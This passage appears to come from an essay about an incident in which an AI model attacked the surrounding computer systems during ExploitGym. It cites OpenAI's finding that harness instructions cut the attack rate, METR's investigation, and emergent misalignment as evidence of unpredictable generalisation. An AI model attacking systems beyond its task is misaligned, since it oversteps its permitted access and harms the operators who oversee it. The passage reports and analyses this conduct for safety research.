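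After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, which change the model's input but not its intelligence. Someone who blames the behaviour on a lack of general intelligence could still reply that a system with good judgement wouldn't need the instructions. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such questions after incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

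Emergent misalignment and the July attack are strong evidence that networks can surprise people by generalising too widely and by being highly capable. They count against the idea that unpredictability comes only from a lack of general intelligence, unless general intelligence includes good judgement about when to apply a lesson and when to stop.
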